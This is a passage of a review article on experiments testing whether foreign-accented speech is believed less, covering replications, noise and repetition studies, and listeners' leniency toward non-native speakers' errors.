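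The students rated statements from non-native speakers as less true (χ² = 52.58, p < 0.0001). A second test compared the native and non-native versions of each of 58 statements and showed the same effect (t = 3.5, p < 0.001), so the result was not due to a few odd sentences. The average drop in rating was 0.46 times the standard deviation of the drops across statements.

It is less clear that the ratings depended on being a native speaker. When the researchers divided the speakers into four groups, the students rated the British highest, followed by the Americans and then the two non-native groups. However, the difference between the American and Czech speakers was not statistically significant (p > 0.3). Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl say they have no clear explanation for this, and call their overall conclusion tentative.

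The statistical model, like the one from 2010, did not allow for differences between speakers. The large χ² reflects thousands of ratings of only 12 voices. Three American voices scored lower than three British ones for no known reason, so three Czech voices could too.

The Czech students also rated Czech speakers no differently from the other non-native speakers (p > 0.8). If accents reduced credibility by making speech harder to understand, the students should have rated Czech speakers as more credible, because their own accent should have been relatively easy for them. In-group preference predicts the same result. A belief that native speakers are better authorities fits the data better, and it would also explain why listeners from other countries showed the same pattern. However, these were university students who had chosen to study English, and people who use English only at work may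 respect native speakers less.

### Experiments in other languages

Stocker's Swiss experiment had the largest sample in the table. She translated the 2010 statements into French and German, replacing three that were unsuitable, and recruited French-speaking and Swiss-German-speaking participants for an online survey. The foreign accents were Italian, English and the accent of the other Swiss language group. Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl report that neither language group rated accented statements differently from native ones.

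Raters considered every statement by the native German speakers fully intelligible, but only about half of those by the English speakers. They missed no more than a few words in most of the rest. In the French version, between 80% and 95% of accented statements were fully intelligible. If the effort of understanding an accent made statements less believable, the English-accented German statements should have lost the most credibility. There were only two voices for each foreign accent, but chance would have had to hide the effect in both surveys, which makes this the most informative of the null results.

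Stocker also asked participants afterwards to match adjectives such as "credible" and "honest" to language groups. French speakers gave most of the favourable words to French, and Swiss-German speakers gave most of them to Swiss German. The participants expressed a preference for their own group when asked, but it did not carry over to their ratings of whether a statement was true.

Foucart and colleagues found a similar split in a registered report, a study that a journal agrees to publish based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. This protects against the usual preference for positive findings. Participants judged whether spoken sentences were true while scalp electrodes recorded the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits poorly with what a person knows or expects.

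Neither the truth judgments nor the N400 differed significantly between native and foreign speakers. When questioned afterwards, however, participants rated the foreign speakers lower on social qualities such as status. An exploratory analysis also found a difference in an earlier brain response related to the sound of the voice, so the participants' brains did register the accent.

Foucart's team had found the same pattern with Dutch listeners, according to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results. Some sentences were true and familiar, some were true but unknown to the listeners, and some contradicted common knowledge. The N400 was larger for unknown and false sentences than for familiar ones, so it was sensitive to what listeners knew, but accent did not change it. The researchers were most interested in the unknown sentences, because listeners had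 to rely on the speaker's knowledge and prejudice about foreigners' knowledge could easily have influenced them. The Dutch listeners still believed both speakers equally.

This null result also has limits. A measure can detect the difference between a familiar fact and a falsehood but miss a 5% shift in how true an unfamiliar claim seems, because the shift is much smaller.

Wetzel and colleagues tested foreignness and unfamiliarity separately, using speakers of French with familiar and unfamiliar native accents and familiar and unfamiliar foreign ones. A native accent that listeners rarely hear may take more effort to understand than a foreign accent they hear every day, so the comparison could in principle separate the effect of effort from that of foreignness. However, native speakers of French did not rate foreign-accented statements as less true, so there was no effect to explain. The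 article appeared in the *Journal of Articles in Support of the Null Hypothesis*, which publishes results that other journals often decline, and Souza and Markman's study appeared in conference proceedings. Null results are generally harder to publish, so the published experiments may understate how often researchers have looked for the effect and failed to find it.

### Learners compared with children

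Truong and Weber compared accented and native adults indirectly, by comparing each group with the same four German children, aged between 6 and 11. In the first experiment, 49 German women heard trivia statements from the children and from four adult learners of German, whose first languages were Arabic, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The women gave both groups' statements an average truth rating of 5.9 on a scale from 0 to 14. In the second experiment, 27 other women heard the children and four native German adults. They rated the children's statements as slightly truer than the adults', at 6.7 against 6.3 (p = 0.04).

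The researchers attribute both results to leniency. They argue that listeners make allowances for anyone with less command of the language, so learners and children benefit equally, and children do better than native adults. They infer that learners would also do better than native adults, although no listener in either experiment compared those two groups.

The learners' 5.9 and the native adults' 6.3 do not support the reverse conclusion, because the two groups of listeners evidently used the scale differently. The children's average rose from 5.9 to 6.7 between the experiments, even though the recordings were the same. The first group of listeners took part online and the second in a laboratory.

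A fairer method uses the children as a common yardstick. According to Truong and Weber's statistical models, learners scored 0.03 below the children and native adults scored 0.37 below them. That puts learners 0.34 above native adults, with a standard error of

√(0.14² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.23.

The 95% range runs from about −0.11 to +0.79. It includes zero, so it remains unproven that listeners favour learners. But it excludes a drop as large as the 0.64 and 0.75 cm that Lev-Ari and Keysar reported in 2010 on a scale of the same length, so the study is better evidence against their effect than for leniency towards learners.

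The calculation assumes that listeners treat children the same way regardless of which adults they also hear, and it ignores differences between individual voices, as the researchers' own models did. Children may also be a special case, because people tend to feel warmly towards them. Truong and Weber accept that this alone could explain the second experiment's results. All the listeners said they had understood every statement, so the learners' speech may not have been hard enough to follow to test the difficulty account.

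### What separates the positive and null results

Reviewers do not always classify these experiments the same way. For example, Truong and Weber list Stocker's among those with "partial effects", although she found no influence of accent on truth ratings. A simple count of successes and failures therefore depends on the reviewer, and it would give Petráž's experiment with six Americans the same weight as Stocker's with 377 participants.

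Differences in method do not explain the conflicting results. Stocker's study and Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl's both started from the 2010 statements but reached opposite conclusions. Mixing accents in one session should make any effect stronger, but listeners in Texas and Switzerland also heard a mixture and showed no bias. The messenger instruction does not explain the results either. Listeners in Chicago, Olomouc and Prague received it and still rated accented speech lower, while listeners in the Dutch experiment had reason to consider what the speaker knew and showed no difference. If prejudice about foreigners' knowledge were responsible, the lower ratings should have appeared in the Dutch experiment and not in those three cities.

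The language of the statements does not fully explain why the results differ. Every positive result in the table came from English, and the experiments in French and German found no effect. But Souza and Markman also found no effect with English statements, and neither did Podlipský and colleagues when they tested native listeners in English.

The listeners' own background comes closest to separating the results. Native listeners mostly showed no bias, with the 2010 experiment as the main exception. Non-native listeners tended to believe native speakers more in two of the three Czech projects, the exception being Petráž's Czech students. Even if this difference is real, it gives little support to Lev-Ari and Keysar's explanation, because the non-native listeners did not believe speech more when it came in the accent they knew best.

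Accent strength is hard to compare across experiments because researchers measured it differently. The Chicago judges rated how hard each speaker was to understand, the Texas judges of Study 2 rated how foreign the speakers sounded, and Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl chose speakers by their level of English. Within experiments, stronger accents have not reliably made listeners more doubtful. Mild and heavy accents scored about the same in the first Chicago experiment, and the hard-to-follow German in Stocker's survey was judged no less credible.

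Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl also describe a 2011 Italian study in which Anna De Meo and colleagues tested Chinese speakers of Italian. Listeners' credibility ratings did not follow the strength of the accent but depended more on the speaker's pitch range and the length of the pauses. Both vary a good deal among people with the same accent, which may partly explain why experiments with only a few speakers disagree.

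## Experiments that change how hard speech is to process

To separate the effect of processing difficulty from that of foreignness, researchers have let listeners practise on an accent, added noise to a native speaker's voice, and played statements twice. Grabka and Lev-Ari reported that practice made British listeners more willing to believe Polish-accented statements, which is the most direct evidence so far that difficulty causes disbelief. But a close replication with the same recordings found neither disbelief of the accented statements nor any benefit from practice. The noise and repetition experiments also found no effect of difficulty, though gaps in both limit what they can rule out.

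### Practising on a Polish accent

Katarzyna Grabka (Boduch-Grabka in the full journal article) and Lev-Ari recruited 220 native speakers of British English and randomly assigned each to hear the same eight short stories read by either British or Polish speakers. Each story was about 179 words long and had a different reader. Everyone then rated 50 trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", on a 100-point scale from false to true. Half of the statements were true, and half were spoken in a British accent and half in a Polish one. Finally, everyone typed out eight sentences spoken by the Polish readers, with a total of 60 content words.

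Barlow and colleagues later repeated the experiment and calculated the original averages from the first study's data. The table shows these averages beside the replication results.

| | After British-accented stories | After Polish-accented stories |
|---|---|---|
| 2021: truth of British-accented statements | 60.48 | 57.96 |
| 2021: truth of Polish-accented statements | 38.23 | 43.77 |
| 2021: gap between the accents | 22.25 | 14.19 |
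| 2021: Polish-accented words typed correctly, of 60 | 35.99 | 51.71 |
| Replication: truth of statements, both accents | 53.20 to 54.83 | 53.20 to 54.83 |
| Replication: Polish-accented words typed correctly, of 60 | 50.47 | 50.10 |

The recalculated truth ratings agree with what Grabka and Lev-Ari reported. In their regression, the gap after British stories was 22.26 points (t = 9.29) and the reduction after Polish stories was 7.71 points (t = −2.40). The raw averages give 22.25 and 8.06. The transcription scores are harder to check because their conference abstract gives the improvement as 2.58 without stating the unit.

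Practice therefore narrowed the gap by about a third. The practised listeners still believed native speakers more, as Lev-Ari acknowledges in the article for general readers.

### Did practice work by improving comprehension?

Listeners might believe Polish speakers more after practice for reasons that have nothing to do with understanding them. The researchers therefore ran a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of practice into a part that passes through comprehension and a part that does not:

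effect of practice = direct effect + (extra words understood × extra belief per word).

The last term comes from comparing listeners who had the same practice but understood different amounts. If those who understood more also believed more, and practice improved understanding, some of the effect of practice could have come through better understanding. The researchers estimated that share at 90.1%.

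Going by the averages in the table, practice raised belief in Polish-accented statements by 5.54 points, and 90.1% of that is about 5 points. Practised listeners also understood 15.72 more words, so those 5 points work out to roughly 0.32 points of belief per extra word.

That is too little to explain most of the gap. Listeners who had heard the British stories missed about 24 of the 60 words. If they had understood every word, their belief in the Polish speakers would have risen by 7.7 points, at 0.32 points per word, leaving about 14.5 points of the 22-point gap. Something the transcription scores did not capture must account for the rest. It could be prejudice, or it could be effort, because people can transcribe speech perfectly and still find it tiring to follow. The researchers thought it quite possible that both contributed.

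The 90.1% figure also depends on an assumption that the experiment could not check. The researchers randomly assigned people to practice, but they could not randomly assign how much people understood. A listener who likes Poles might listen more patiently, and so understand more, and might also be more inclined to believe them. The analysis would then attribute an effect of attitude to comprehension. The Hong Kong study by Shum and colleagues gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because students who felt more threatened by Mainland Chinese people rated their accents as harder to understand.

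Barlow and colleagues point out a flaw in the transcription test, which Grabka and Lev-Ari had also acknowledged. The eight sentences came from the Polish-accented stories, so the practised group had already heard those exact recordings. The other group had heard the same sentences in British voices. A higher score might therefore reflect memory of the recordings instead of a better grasp of the accent.

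The same problem affects the voices in the truth-rating task. Barlow and colleagues note that all the recordings came from a single set of 16 speakers. Listeners who practised on Polish-accented stories got to know eight speakers' voices, and some or all of those speakers then read them trivia. People may trust a familiar voice for reasons other than how easy it is to understand.

The ratings of the British speakers fit this explanation. Listeners who had heard the Polish stories rated these speakers 2.5 points lower than the other group did, which accounts for nearly a third of the narrowing. Practice with a Polish accent should not make British speech harder to understand. But each group gave higher ratings than the other did to the speakers it had already heard, as one would expect if familiar voices seem more credible. A contrast effect could produce the same pattern, since British speech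 might seem less easy by comparison once Polish speech had become easier. A third group that heard no stories would have shown whether practice raised belief in one accent or lowered it in the other. The 2.5-point difference is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

Practice may change how people feel about a speaker, and even a perfect comprehension test would not solve that problem. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, Rovetti, Sumantry and Russo (2023) found that hearing more non-native speech made listening easier and improved opinions of the speaker. Easier listening may have caused the better opinions, or exposure may have produced the two effects separately.

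### Why the 2021 gap was so large

The gap of 22 points on a 100-point scale is more than four times as large as the gaps in the first 2010 experiment (4.6% and 5.4% of the scale). The average for Polish speakers was well below the midpoint, so these listeners tended to think the accented statements were false, whereas listeners in Chicago had been close to undecided about every speaker.

The instructions may have contributed. The Chicago researchers tried to hide the purpose of their study and stressed that the speakers were only reading aloud. Barlow and colleagues instead told participants, in text adapted from Lev-Ari's materials, that police learn to evaluate statements by victims and witnesses, and that the study concerned how members of the public do this. They added that Poles are the largest group of UK residents born abroad, at around 853,000, and that some of the speakers might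 therefore be Polish. Listeners who read this had a reason to be suspicious and knew which nationality to expect.

The participants' backgrounds may also have affected the results. Grabka and Lev-Ari recruited people through contacts, mailing lists and social media. Participants often worked in the public sector, for example in the police, but the researchers do not report what proportion did. Police officers might be more sceptical of recorded statements than students are, though this would lower their ratings of Polish speakers in particular only if they doubted Poles more than other people.

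Neither explanation is proven, and the instructions alone cannot explain the gap, because the replication used nearly the same text and found no gap. But a 22-point difference would be surprising if ease of processing were its only cause. Hearing a statement twice is a well-established way to make it seem truer, yet it raised ratings by only 12% or 13% of the scale in the Italian experiment described below. Either these listeners found the Polish accent unusually hard to process, or something else added to the gap.

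### The replication

Barlow and colleagues repeated the experiment in November 2022, after publicly registering their hypotheses and planned analyses. They used the original recordings, and Lev-Ari supplied the attention questions, some of the instructions and the list of sentences for the transcription test. They recruited 222 people in England through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They dropped four who failed the attention questions and two who had technical problems, which left 216.

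These listeners rated the Polish and British speakers' statements about equally true, whichever stories they had heard. All four averages were between 53.20 and 54.83.

The replication's model coded the two accents as +1 and −1, so the estimated gap between them is twice the reported coefficient of 0.41, or 0.82 points. The 95% range extends about five points on either side. That excludes the original gap of 22 points and the 14 points that remained after practice, but it does not clearly exclude a gap of about five points, the size reported in 2010. The estimate for practice is more precise. Practice changed the gap by 0.84 points, give or take 2.3, compared with nearly eight in the original study.

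Barlow and colleagues checked whether their analysis had hidden an effect. They rescaled each person's ratings to have the same spread, in case listeners had used only the middle of the scale. They also ran the original study's exact statistical model, and removed 27 people who had taken more than 40 minutes, had some experience of Polish or had a mainly non-British social circle. None of these changes produced an effect of accent or practice.

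According to the replication paper, the results are still compatible with the processing-difficulty account. Practice did not improve comprehension, since both groups typed about 50 of the 60 words correctly. If the speech was equally hard for both groups to process, the account predicts no difference in belief.

This defence of the claim about practice is fair, because listeners who had not practised already understood the Polish speakers as well as those who had. Practice therefore had nothing to improve, and the replication could not test whether better comprehension leads to more belief.

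The defence is weaker for the difference between accents. The transcription test contained only Polish-accented sentences, so it compared two groups of listeners on the same speech. The replication did not measure whether listeners found Polish-accented speech harder to process than British-accented speech. They may well have, just as Munro and Derwing's listeners took longer to judge Mandarin-accented statements. If so, the extra effort did not make the Polish speakers' statements noticeably less believable.

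Comparing the two studies raises a further problem for the account. The practised listeners in the 2021 study typed 51.71 words correctly, slightly more than either group in the replication. They still rated the Polish speakers 14 points lower than the British ones, while the replication's listeners rated the two about equally. If comprehension determined belief, listeners who understood the accent equally well should have believed the speakers to a similar degree. The scores may not be exactly comparable, because the replication counted only exact matches, including spelling, and the original article does not give its rule. If the replication's rule was stricter, its listeners understood slightly more than their scores reflect, but this could not explain a 14-point gap among people who already scored 51.71.

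The unusual result is the score of 35.99 from the 2021 listeners who had heard British stories. Before the transcription test, they had heard 25 trivia statements in Polish accents, as well as the test sentences themselves, clearly spoken in British voices. They still missed 40% of the words, while the equivalent group in the replication missed about 16%. Hearing the same recordings again is not enough to explain the difference between the original groups, because practised listeners in the replication had the same advantage and gained nothing from it. Any benefit may have been hard to detect, though, because both replication groups already understood most of the words.

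Barlow and colleagues suggest that their participants may have heard more accents in daily life. Most knew some of a second language. The replication excluded people only if their social circle was mainly Polish, whereas the original study excluded anyone with a Polish friend or relative. The replication also required headphones and a perfect score on a sound check, which would have helped listeners follow unfamiliar speech. These differences could explain why the replication's listeners understood more, but not why understanding more went with a 14-point gap in one study and no gap in the other.

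Participants in the replication also completed a questionnaire, rating their agreement with six items about Polish migrants, such as "Polish migrants take jobs away from English people". Those who agreed more with the stereotypes rated the spoken statements as less true, equally so for British and Polish accents. They may simply have been more sceptical in general.

This is weak evidence against prejudice, because none of the six statements concerned honesty or knowledge of general facts. The closest were about education and command of English. Believing that Poles have a stronger work ethic counted as a sign of bias, but someone who believes this might trust Polish speakers more. The measure also relied on participants admitting their views, and they answered after hearing Polish speakers for much of the session.

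The replication deserves more weight than the original on whether British listeners disbelieve these Polish-accented recordings. It used the same recordings and about as many listeners, and its analysis was chosen in advance. FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust in What Nonnative Speakers*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists it as the only replication and marks it "failed". That label is accurate for the ratings, but the idea that practice increases belief by improving comprehension remains largely untested. A proper test would need an accent that listeners clearly struggle with, and new speakers and sentences to measure whether practice had helped.

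### Adding noise to a native voice

If the effort of processing speech is enough by itself to lower belief, people should doubt a native speaker's statements more as background noise gets louder. Souza and Markman tested this before running the Texas accent experiments described earlier.

One native English speaker recorded 70 trivia statements, of which 22 were fillers. In Study 1a, the researchers mixed the recordings with white noise at three signal-to-noise ratios. The speech was 17, 12 or 6 decibels louder than the noise, and was hardest to follow at 6. Twenty-six students rated the truth of each statement from 0 to 10.

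A separate group of 24 people had rated how difficult the recordings were to understand, and the noise level affected their ratings (F(4,80) = 60.59, p < 0.0001). The ratings differed reliably between every pair of noise levels except the two quietest. The researchers had also tried noise as loud as the speech, but left it out of the truth-rating task because it made the recordings so difficult to understand (8.30 on average) that people might have missed the statements altogether.

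The truth ratings were very similar at all three noise levels (F(2,50) = 0.81, p = 0.45). Souza and Markman wondered whether the unfamiliar hiss had stopped people from engaging with the task, so in Study 1b they replaced it with babble, the sound of many people talking at once. The truth ratings of twelve new listeners also showed no effect of noise. That result means little, because the three levels of babble did not differ reliably in the difficulty check.

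The researchers then made the babble louder, so that the speech ranged from 8 decibels above it to 2 decibels below. This time, people who rated difficulty noticed clear differences between most of the levels. Thirteen more listeners rated the truth of the statements, and again the noise had no reliable effect (F(2,24) = 0.43).

These are small groups, but each person rated 16 statements at each noise level, which helps. For Study 1a, the calculation used earlier for Study 2 gives a standard error for the difference between two levels of roughly

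2.85 × √(2/16) / √26 ≈ 0.20 points.

An effect as large as the 2010 accent gaps would be about half a point on this scale, or two and a half standard errors. Study 1a had roughly a 70% chance of detecting it. With 13 listeners, the standard error rises to 0.28 points and the chance falls below 50%. Two null results are still some evidence against an effect of that size, but the studies could easily have missed a smaller one.

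The larger weakness is that nobody rated the truth of statements without noise. The researchers left those recordings out so that people would not become suspicious about the noise. But in Reber and Schwarz's experiment with coloured print, people judged statements true more often than chance when the text was easy to read, and at chance level when it was harder. If clear speech is likewise believed more, and noise merely removes that advantage, all the noisy versions would get about the same ratings. The average in Study 1a was 4.80 on a scale from 0 to 10, close to the midpoint, as this explanation predicts. We would expect the same average if people were guessing about obscure facts, so only a noise-free condition could distinguish the two explanations.

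A strong foreign accent is almost as obvious a source of strain as background babble, so defenders of the processing-difficulty account can't easily argue that the babble was too obvious to mislead listeners. Poor sound quality is also as easy to notice as babble, yet the earlier finding was that it made people think less of scientists' talks. The different results may have more to do with the question listeners answered, since an overall impression has more room to affect a judgment of whether a talk is compelling than a rating of one sentence as true or false.

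Another possible reason, according to Souza and Markman, is that noise and accents interfere with speech differently. Noise covers part of the sound, but much of the useful information in speech lies in a few bursts of energy at particular pitches and moments, so noise that falls elsewhere does little damage. An accent changes the speech sounds themselves. This difference might affect how well people understand speech, but it is a poor defence of the idea that people respond to how hard listening feels, because the raters had found the noisier recordings harder.

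### Repeating statements in native and foreign accents

Lorenzoni and colleagues used the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more when it is repeated, to test whether a foreign accent makes speech harder to process. They reasoned that a sentence that is hard to understand the first time leaves a weaker trace in memory, so repeating it increases belief less. Hawkins and Hoch had already found that repetition increases belief more for statements that people find easy to understand.

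The researchers recruited 60 native speakers of Italian online and randomly assigned them to hear either only native speakers or only foreign ones. Each group heard 20 speakers. Listeners first heard 40 statements, such as "Leprosy is caused by a bacterium", and said whether each was interesting. After five minutes of simple arithmetic, they heard the same 40 statements mixed with 40 new ones and rated how true each was, from 1 to 6. Half of each group heard one set of 40 twice, and the other half heard the other set twice. The statements were spoken both times, whereas an earlier Spanish study of regional accents switched to written text for the ratings.

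| | New statements | Repeated statements | Gain from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 3.58 | 4.17 | 0.59 |
| Foreign speakers | 3.50 | 4.15 | 0.65 |

Repetition increased belief by about the same amount in both groups. If anything, the gain was slightly larger for the foreign speakers, the opposite of the prediction.

The new statements provide a simpler comparison, similar to the 2010 experiment. Foreign speakers averaged 0.08 points lower, a difference well within chance (p = 0.39). But with only about 30 people in each group, the estimate is not very precise. Converted roughly into points on the rating scale, the 95% range extends to a score 0.24 points lower for foreign speakers. The gaps in the 2010 experiment would equal 0.23 to 0.27 points here, so a drop of that size is unlikely but not quite ruled out.

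The experiment was at least sensitive enough to detect a normal effect of repetition. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The simple average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.57, which means that repeated and new statements differed by 0.57 standard deviations after a correction for small samples. But small studies tended to report larger effects, which is often a sign that researchers have left disappointing results unpublished.

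To correct for this, Ye and colleagues estimated how the effect changes with a study's precision, then calculated what a perfectly precise study would find. This reduced the average to 0.37 (95% range 0.30 to 0.44), so the older figure of 0.49 given earlier for repetition was probably too high. In studies where participants got no hint about which statements were true, the corrected figure was 0.43. Dividing the gains in the Italian experiment by the standard deviations of the ratings of new statements gives similar figures, 0.47 for the native speakers and 0.46 for the foreign ones.

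The meta-analysis also provides indirect evidence on whether the Italian listeners distrusted the foreign speakers. In some of its experiments, researchers told participants that everything a particular source said was false. Repetition then no longer increased belief, with a corrected effect of −0.21 (range −0.44 to 0.02). Repetition had its full effect on belief in the foreign speakers' statements, so listeners evidently did not treat them like statements from a source known to be wrong. However, a mild suspicion of foreigners might be too weak to cancel the effect of repetition.

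The experiment has a serious problem as a test of processing difficulty, though, because its listeners did not reliably find the foreign speakers harder to understand. At the end of the session, they rated the native speakers' intelligibility at 5.30 out of 6 and the foreign speakers' at 5.07 (z = 1.73, just short of the usual significance threshold), although they did hear that the foreign speakers had accents. In arguing against the processing-difficulty account, the researchers assume that foreign-accented speech is harder to process, but their listeners' ratings only weakly support that assumption.

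The foreign-accented speech may have been harder to process at the start. Listeners had heard each speaker six times by the time they rated intelligibility, and a separate group who heard only one sentence from each speaker rated the foreign speakers as less intelligible. The researchers had chosen speakers from 16 countries partly to prevent listeners from getting used to any one accent. If listeners had doubted the foreign speakers at first and then adapted, their ratings should have changed over the session differently from those of the native group. Lorenzoni and colleagues found no such difference.

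The researchers had each Italian listener hear only native or only foreign speakers, to limit prejudice. This may also have weakened any effect of difficulty, because people judge ease partly by comparison. In the published *Peer Review File* for the meta-analysis, reviewers note that repetition has a larger effect when people judge a mixture of repeated and new statements than when they judge only repeated ones. The Italian listeners heard such a mixture, but could not compare native and foreign accents. If they had heard both, an effect of accent might have appeared, but prejudice might also have affected their judgments.

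Repetition does more than make a statement easier to process. *Illusory implications*, which reviews competing theories and reports new experiments, describes one view that people at first believe any idea they encounter and must make an effort to reject it, so a past encounter can leave some belief behind even without a feeling of ease. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, which modelled the speed of people's answers, concluded that repetition makes a statement easier to take in, but also biases people towards answering "true" and speeds up the build-up of evidence for that answer. An accent could make people slower to take in a statement without changing the other two effects, and the overall gain from repetition might then hardly change.

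Lorenzoni and colleagues also tested whether listeners' opinions of the speakers had influenced the truth ratings. They asked 109 other Italians to judge the 40 voices on 11 traits, with about ten people for each trait. The foreign speakers were rated lower on eight traits, including competence (4.69 against 5.20 on a scale from 1 to 7), honesty (4.14 against 4.72) and trustworthiness (5.39 against 5.54). There was no reliable difference in how educated, friendly or sociable the speakers sounded. None of the traits improved the researchers' model of the truth ratings.

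The judges evidently thought less of the foreign speakers, but the people who rated the statements believed them about as much as the native speakers. Each judge had heard native and foreign speakers say the same sentence one after another, which makes the accent the most obvious thing to compare. The people who rated the statements each heard only one kind of speaker, so they may never have formed the same low opinion.

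## What people infer about a non-native speaker

Listeners can tell from an accent that a speaker is foreign, and they may judge her statements differently because of it, even when she is easy to understand. To study this separately from listening effort, researchers have presented statements in writing and changed only who had supposedly said them. Italian readers believed such statements slightly more when the supposed speaker was a foreigner. Listeners also excuse odd sentences more readily when a non-native speaker says them. Yet in hiring experiments people consistently prefer candidates with standard accents, so people who think less of a speaker do not always doubt her statements.

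### Written statements attributed to a foreigner

In *Pragmatic and knowledge range lenience towards foreigners* (2022), Lorenzoni, Pagliarini and colleagues gave native Italian speakers short biographies of two students at the University of Padua, Claudia from Rome and Svetlana from Moldova. Both were doing well in their courses and had such strong accents that classmates made fun of them. Participants then rated written sentences that each woman had supposedly said. They heard no voices, so the two women's sentences were equally easy to process.

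In the first test with obscure facts, 239 people rated 20 statements, such as "The capital of Botswana is Gaborone", on how much sense they made, from 1 to 5. The Moldovan's statements averaged 2.99 and the Roman's 2.95 (p = 0.03). The gap is only 1% of the scale, and a statement can make sense without being true.

A further study therefore had 115 readers rate the truth of 80 obscure statements directly, on a slider from 1 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). A Lithuanian replaced the Moldovan because her language is less similar to Italian, and each woman's face and national flag appeared beside her statements. Readers rated the Lithuanian's statements 50.19 on average and the Italian's 48.68. The difference in the statistical model was 1.52 points (95% range about 0.6 to 2.5), or roughly a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings. As a share of the scale, this is about a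 third as large as the gaps in the first Chicago experiment, and in the opposite direction.

The researchers call this "knowledge lenience". An Italian reader who has never heard of Gaborone, the capital of Botswana, may assume that another Italian hasn't either and is probably guessing. A foreigner had a different upbringing and may know things the reader does not. If so, the foreigner's advantage should be largest for facts about her own part of the world and disappear for facts about Italy. The study did not test this, and a Lithuanian has no obvious reason to know Botswana's capital better than an Italian does. The study also did not ask readers how much they thought each woman knew.

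The researchers had borrowed their method from *Sins of omission are more likely to be forgiven in non-native speakers* (Fairchild and Papafragou, 2018), which did ask people how much they thought a foreigner knew. Sixty Americans rated how much a student from Boston or one from China knew about 20 topics, and the ratings did not differ. But these were everyday topics, such as dogs, and nobody would expect a foreigner to know more about them.

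Sympathy is another possible explanation. The Italian readers rated the Lithuanian as more pleasant and slightly more trustworthy (5.56 against 5.38 out of 7), but those who preferred her as a person did not believe her statements more than other readers did. In the later Italian experiment with repeated statements, judges who heard voices found the foreigners less trustworthy. The readers' good opinion of the Lithuanian may therefore have depended on her friendly biography or on not hearing an accent.

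The comparison with Claudia is a bigger problem. She was a Roman whose classmates in a northern city mocked her accent, so readers who look down on Roman speech could have produced the same gap without favouring foreigners. Readers also judged both women in one session, with flags on the screen, so some may have guessed that the study was about prejudice and tried to be fair. Lorenzoni and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Foucart's team, in which people watched short videos of native and foreign speakers and then rated written sentences attributed to them. The ratings did not differ. The evidence that readers trust a foreigner's facts more is therefore suggestive, and any effect is small.

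### Repairing an odd sentence

There is stronger evidence that people make allowances for a non-native speaker's wording. In *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017) studied sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter." Literally, this means that the mother gave her daughter to a candle, but a listener can assume that the speaker left out "to" and meant that the daughter received the candle.

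The researchers describe this choice with Bayes' theorem:

P(meant, given what was heard) ∝ P(meant) × P(meant → heard).

The first term on the right is how likely anyone is to want to say a given sentence. The second is how likely a slip of the tongue or a mishearing is to turn that sentence into the one the listener heard.

As an invented example, suppose people are 100 times as likely to talk about giving a candle to a daughter as about giving a daughter to a candle. If a listener expects a native speaker to drop "to" once in 200 such sentences, the sensible meaning gets a weight of 100 × 1/200 = 0.5, against about 1 for the literal meaning. Its probability is therefore 0.5/1.5, or one third. If the listener expects a non-native speaker to drop the word once in 100 sentences, the two weights are equal and the probability rises to one half. The literal meaning is equally implausible in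 both cases, so the increase comes only from the higher expected error rate.

The experiments tested this with recordings by two men, who each read the sentences with and without a foreign accent. One was an Israeli who spoke near-native English, and the other was a Canadian actor who imitated a Hindi accent. After each sentence, American listeners answered a question that showed how they had understood it, such as whether the daughter had received something. The first three experiments included 840 people. For sentences like the one about the candle, listeners chose the literal meaning about 57% of the time when the speaker had no foreign accent and 37% when he had one.

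In three repeat experiments with another 807 people, the accented speaker also said some sensible sentences. Listeners now took the implausible sentences literally 52% of the time when the speaker had no accent and 44% of the time when the speaker had one. The theory would predict this smaller gap, since a speaker who often makes sense seems less prone to errors.

The speaker's accent made no reliable difference to how listeners interpreted sentences such as "The ball kicked the girl", which they nearly always took literally. To interpret that sentence as "The ball was kicked by the girl", a listener has to assume that the speaker dropped two words, which is much less likely than dropping one.

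To check whether listeners had misheard the accented speech, the researchers asked 480 other people to write down the sentences. The transcribers made errors in fewer than 2% of cases for most sentence types and in 5.9% for the accented version of the candle type, so mishearing can't explain a 20-point gap. The effort of listening might still explain it, because someone working hard to follow an accent may assume the plausible meaning.

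Fairchild and Papafragou used written text to rule out the effort of understanding an accent. They asked 114 Americans to rate how much sense sentences made on a scale of 1 to 5. Some sentences, such as "Some dogs are mammals", were true but odd, because all dogs are mammals. These averaged 3.02 when attributed to a student from China and 2.85 when attributed to one from Boston. Plainly false sentences were not rated higher when attributed to the student from China, so readers were not accepting whatever the foreigner said.

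In a second experiment with 180 people, they added a Chinese student with "no Chinese accent whatsoever". Readers rated her odd sentences about the same as the Bostonian's, and lower than those of the Chinese student with a strong accent. Readers were apparently making allowances for poor English, not simply for being foreign. The Padua team later found the same leniency towards odd sentences among 244 Italian readers, though the gap was only 0.06 points.

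Chen, Chau and Schroeder (2026), in *People leniently interpret sentences from second-language accented and language disordered speakers*, repeated the work on sentence repair, and FORRT's online atlas records the replication as successful. Listeners were again lenient towards second-language speakers, and also towards people with language disorders. Since people with language disorders are not necessarily foreign, this extension supports the idea that listeners respond to the errors they expect.

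Leniency can also affect whether a speaker seems honest. In *Listeners evaluate native and non-native speakers differently*, Ip and Papafragou (2021) showed 576 Americans an illustrated story about a woman who telephones the owner of a burgled mansion. In one version, she stands in front of some apples and a pile of cash and says only "They left some apples". A bilingual woman recorded the caller's lines in native English, accented English, and accented English with grammatical errors.

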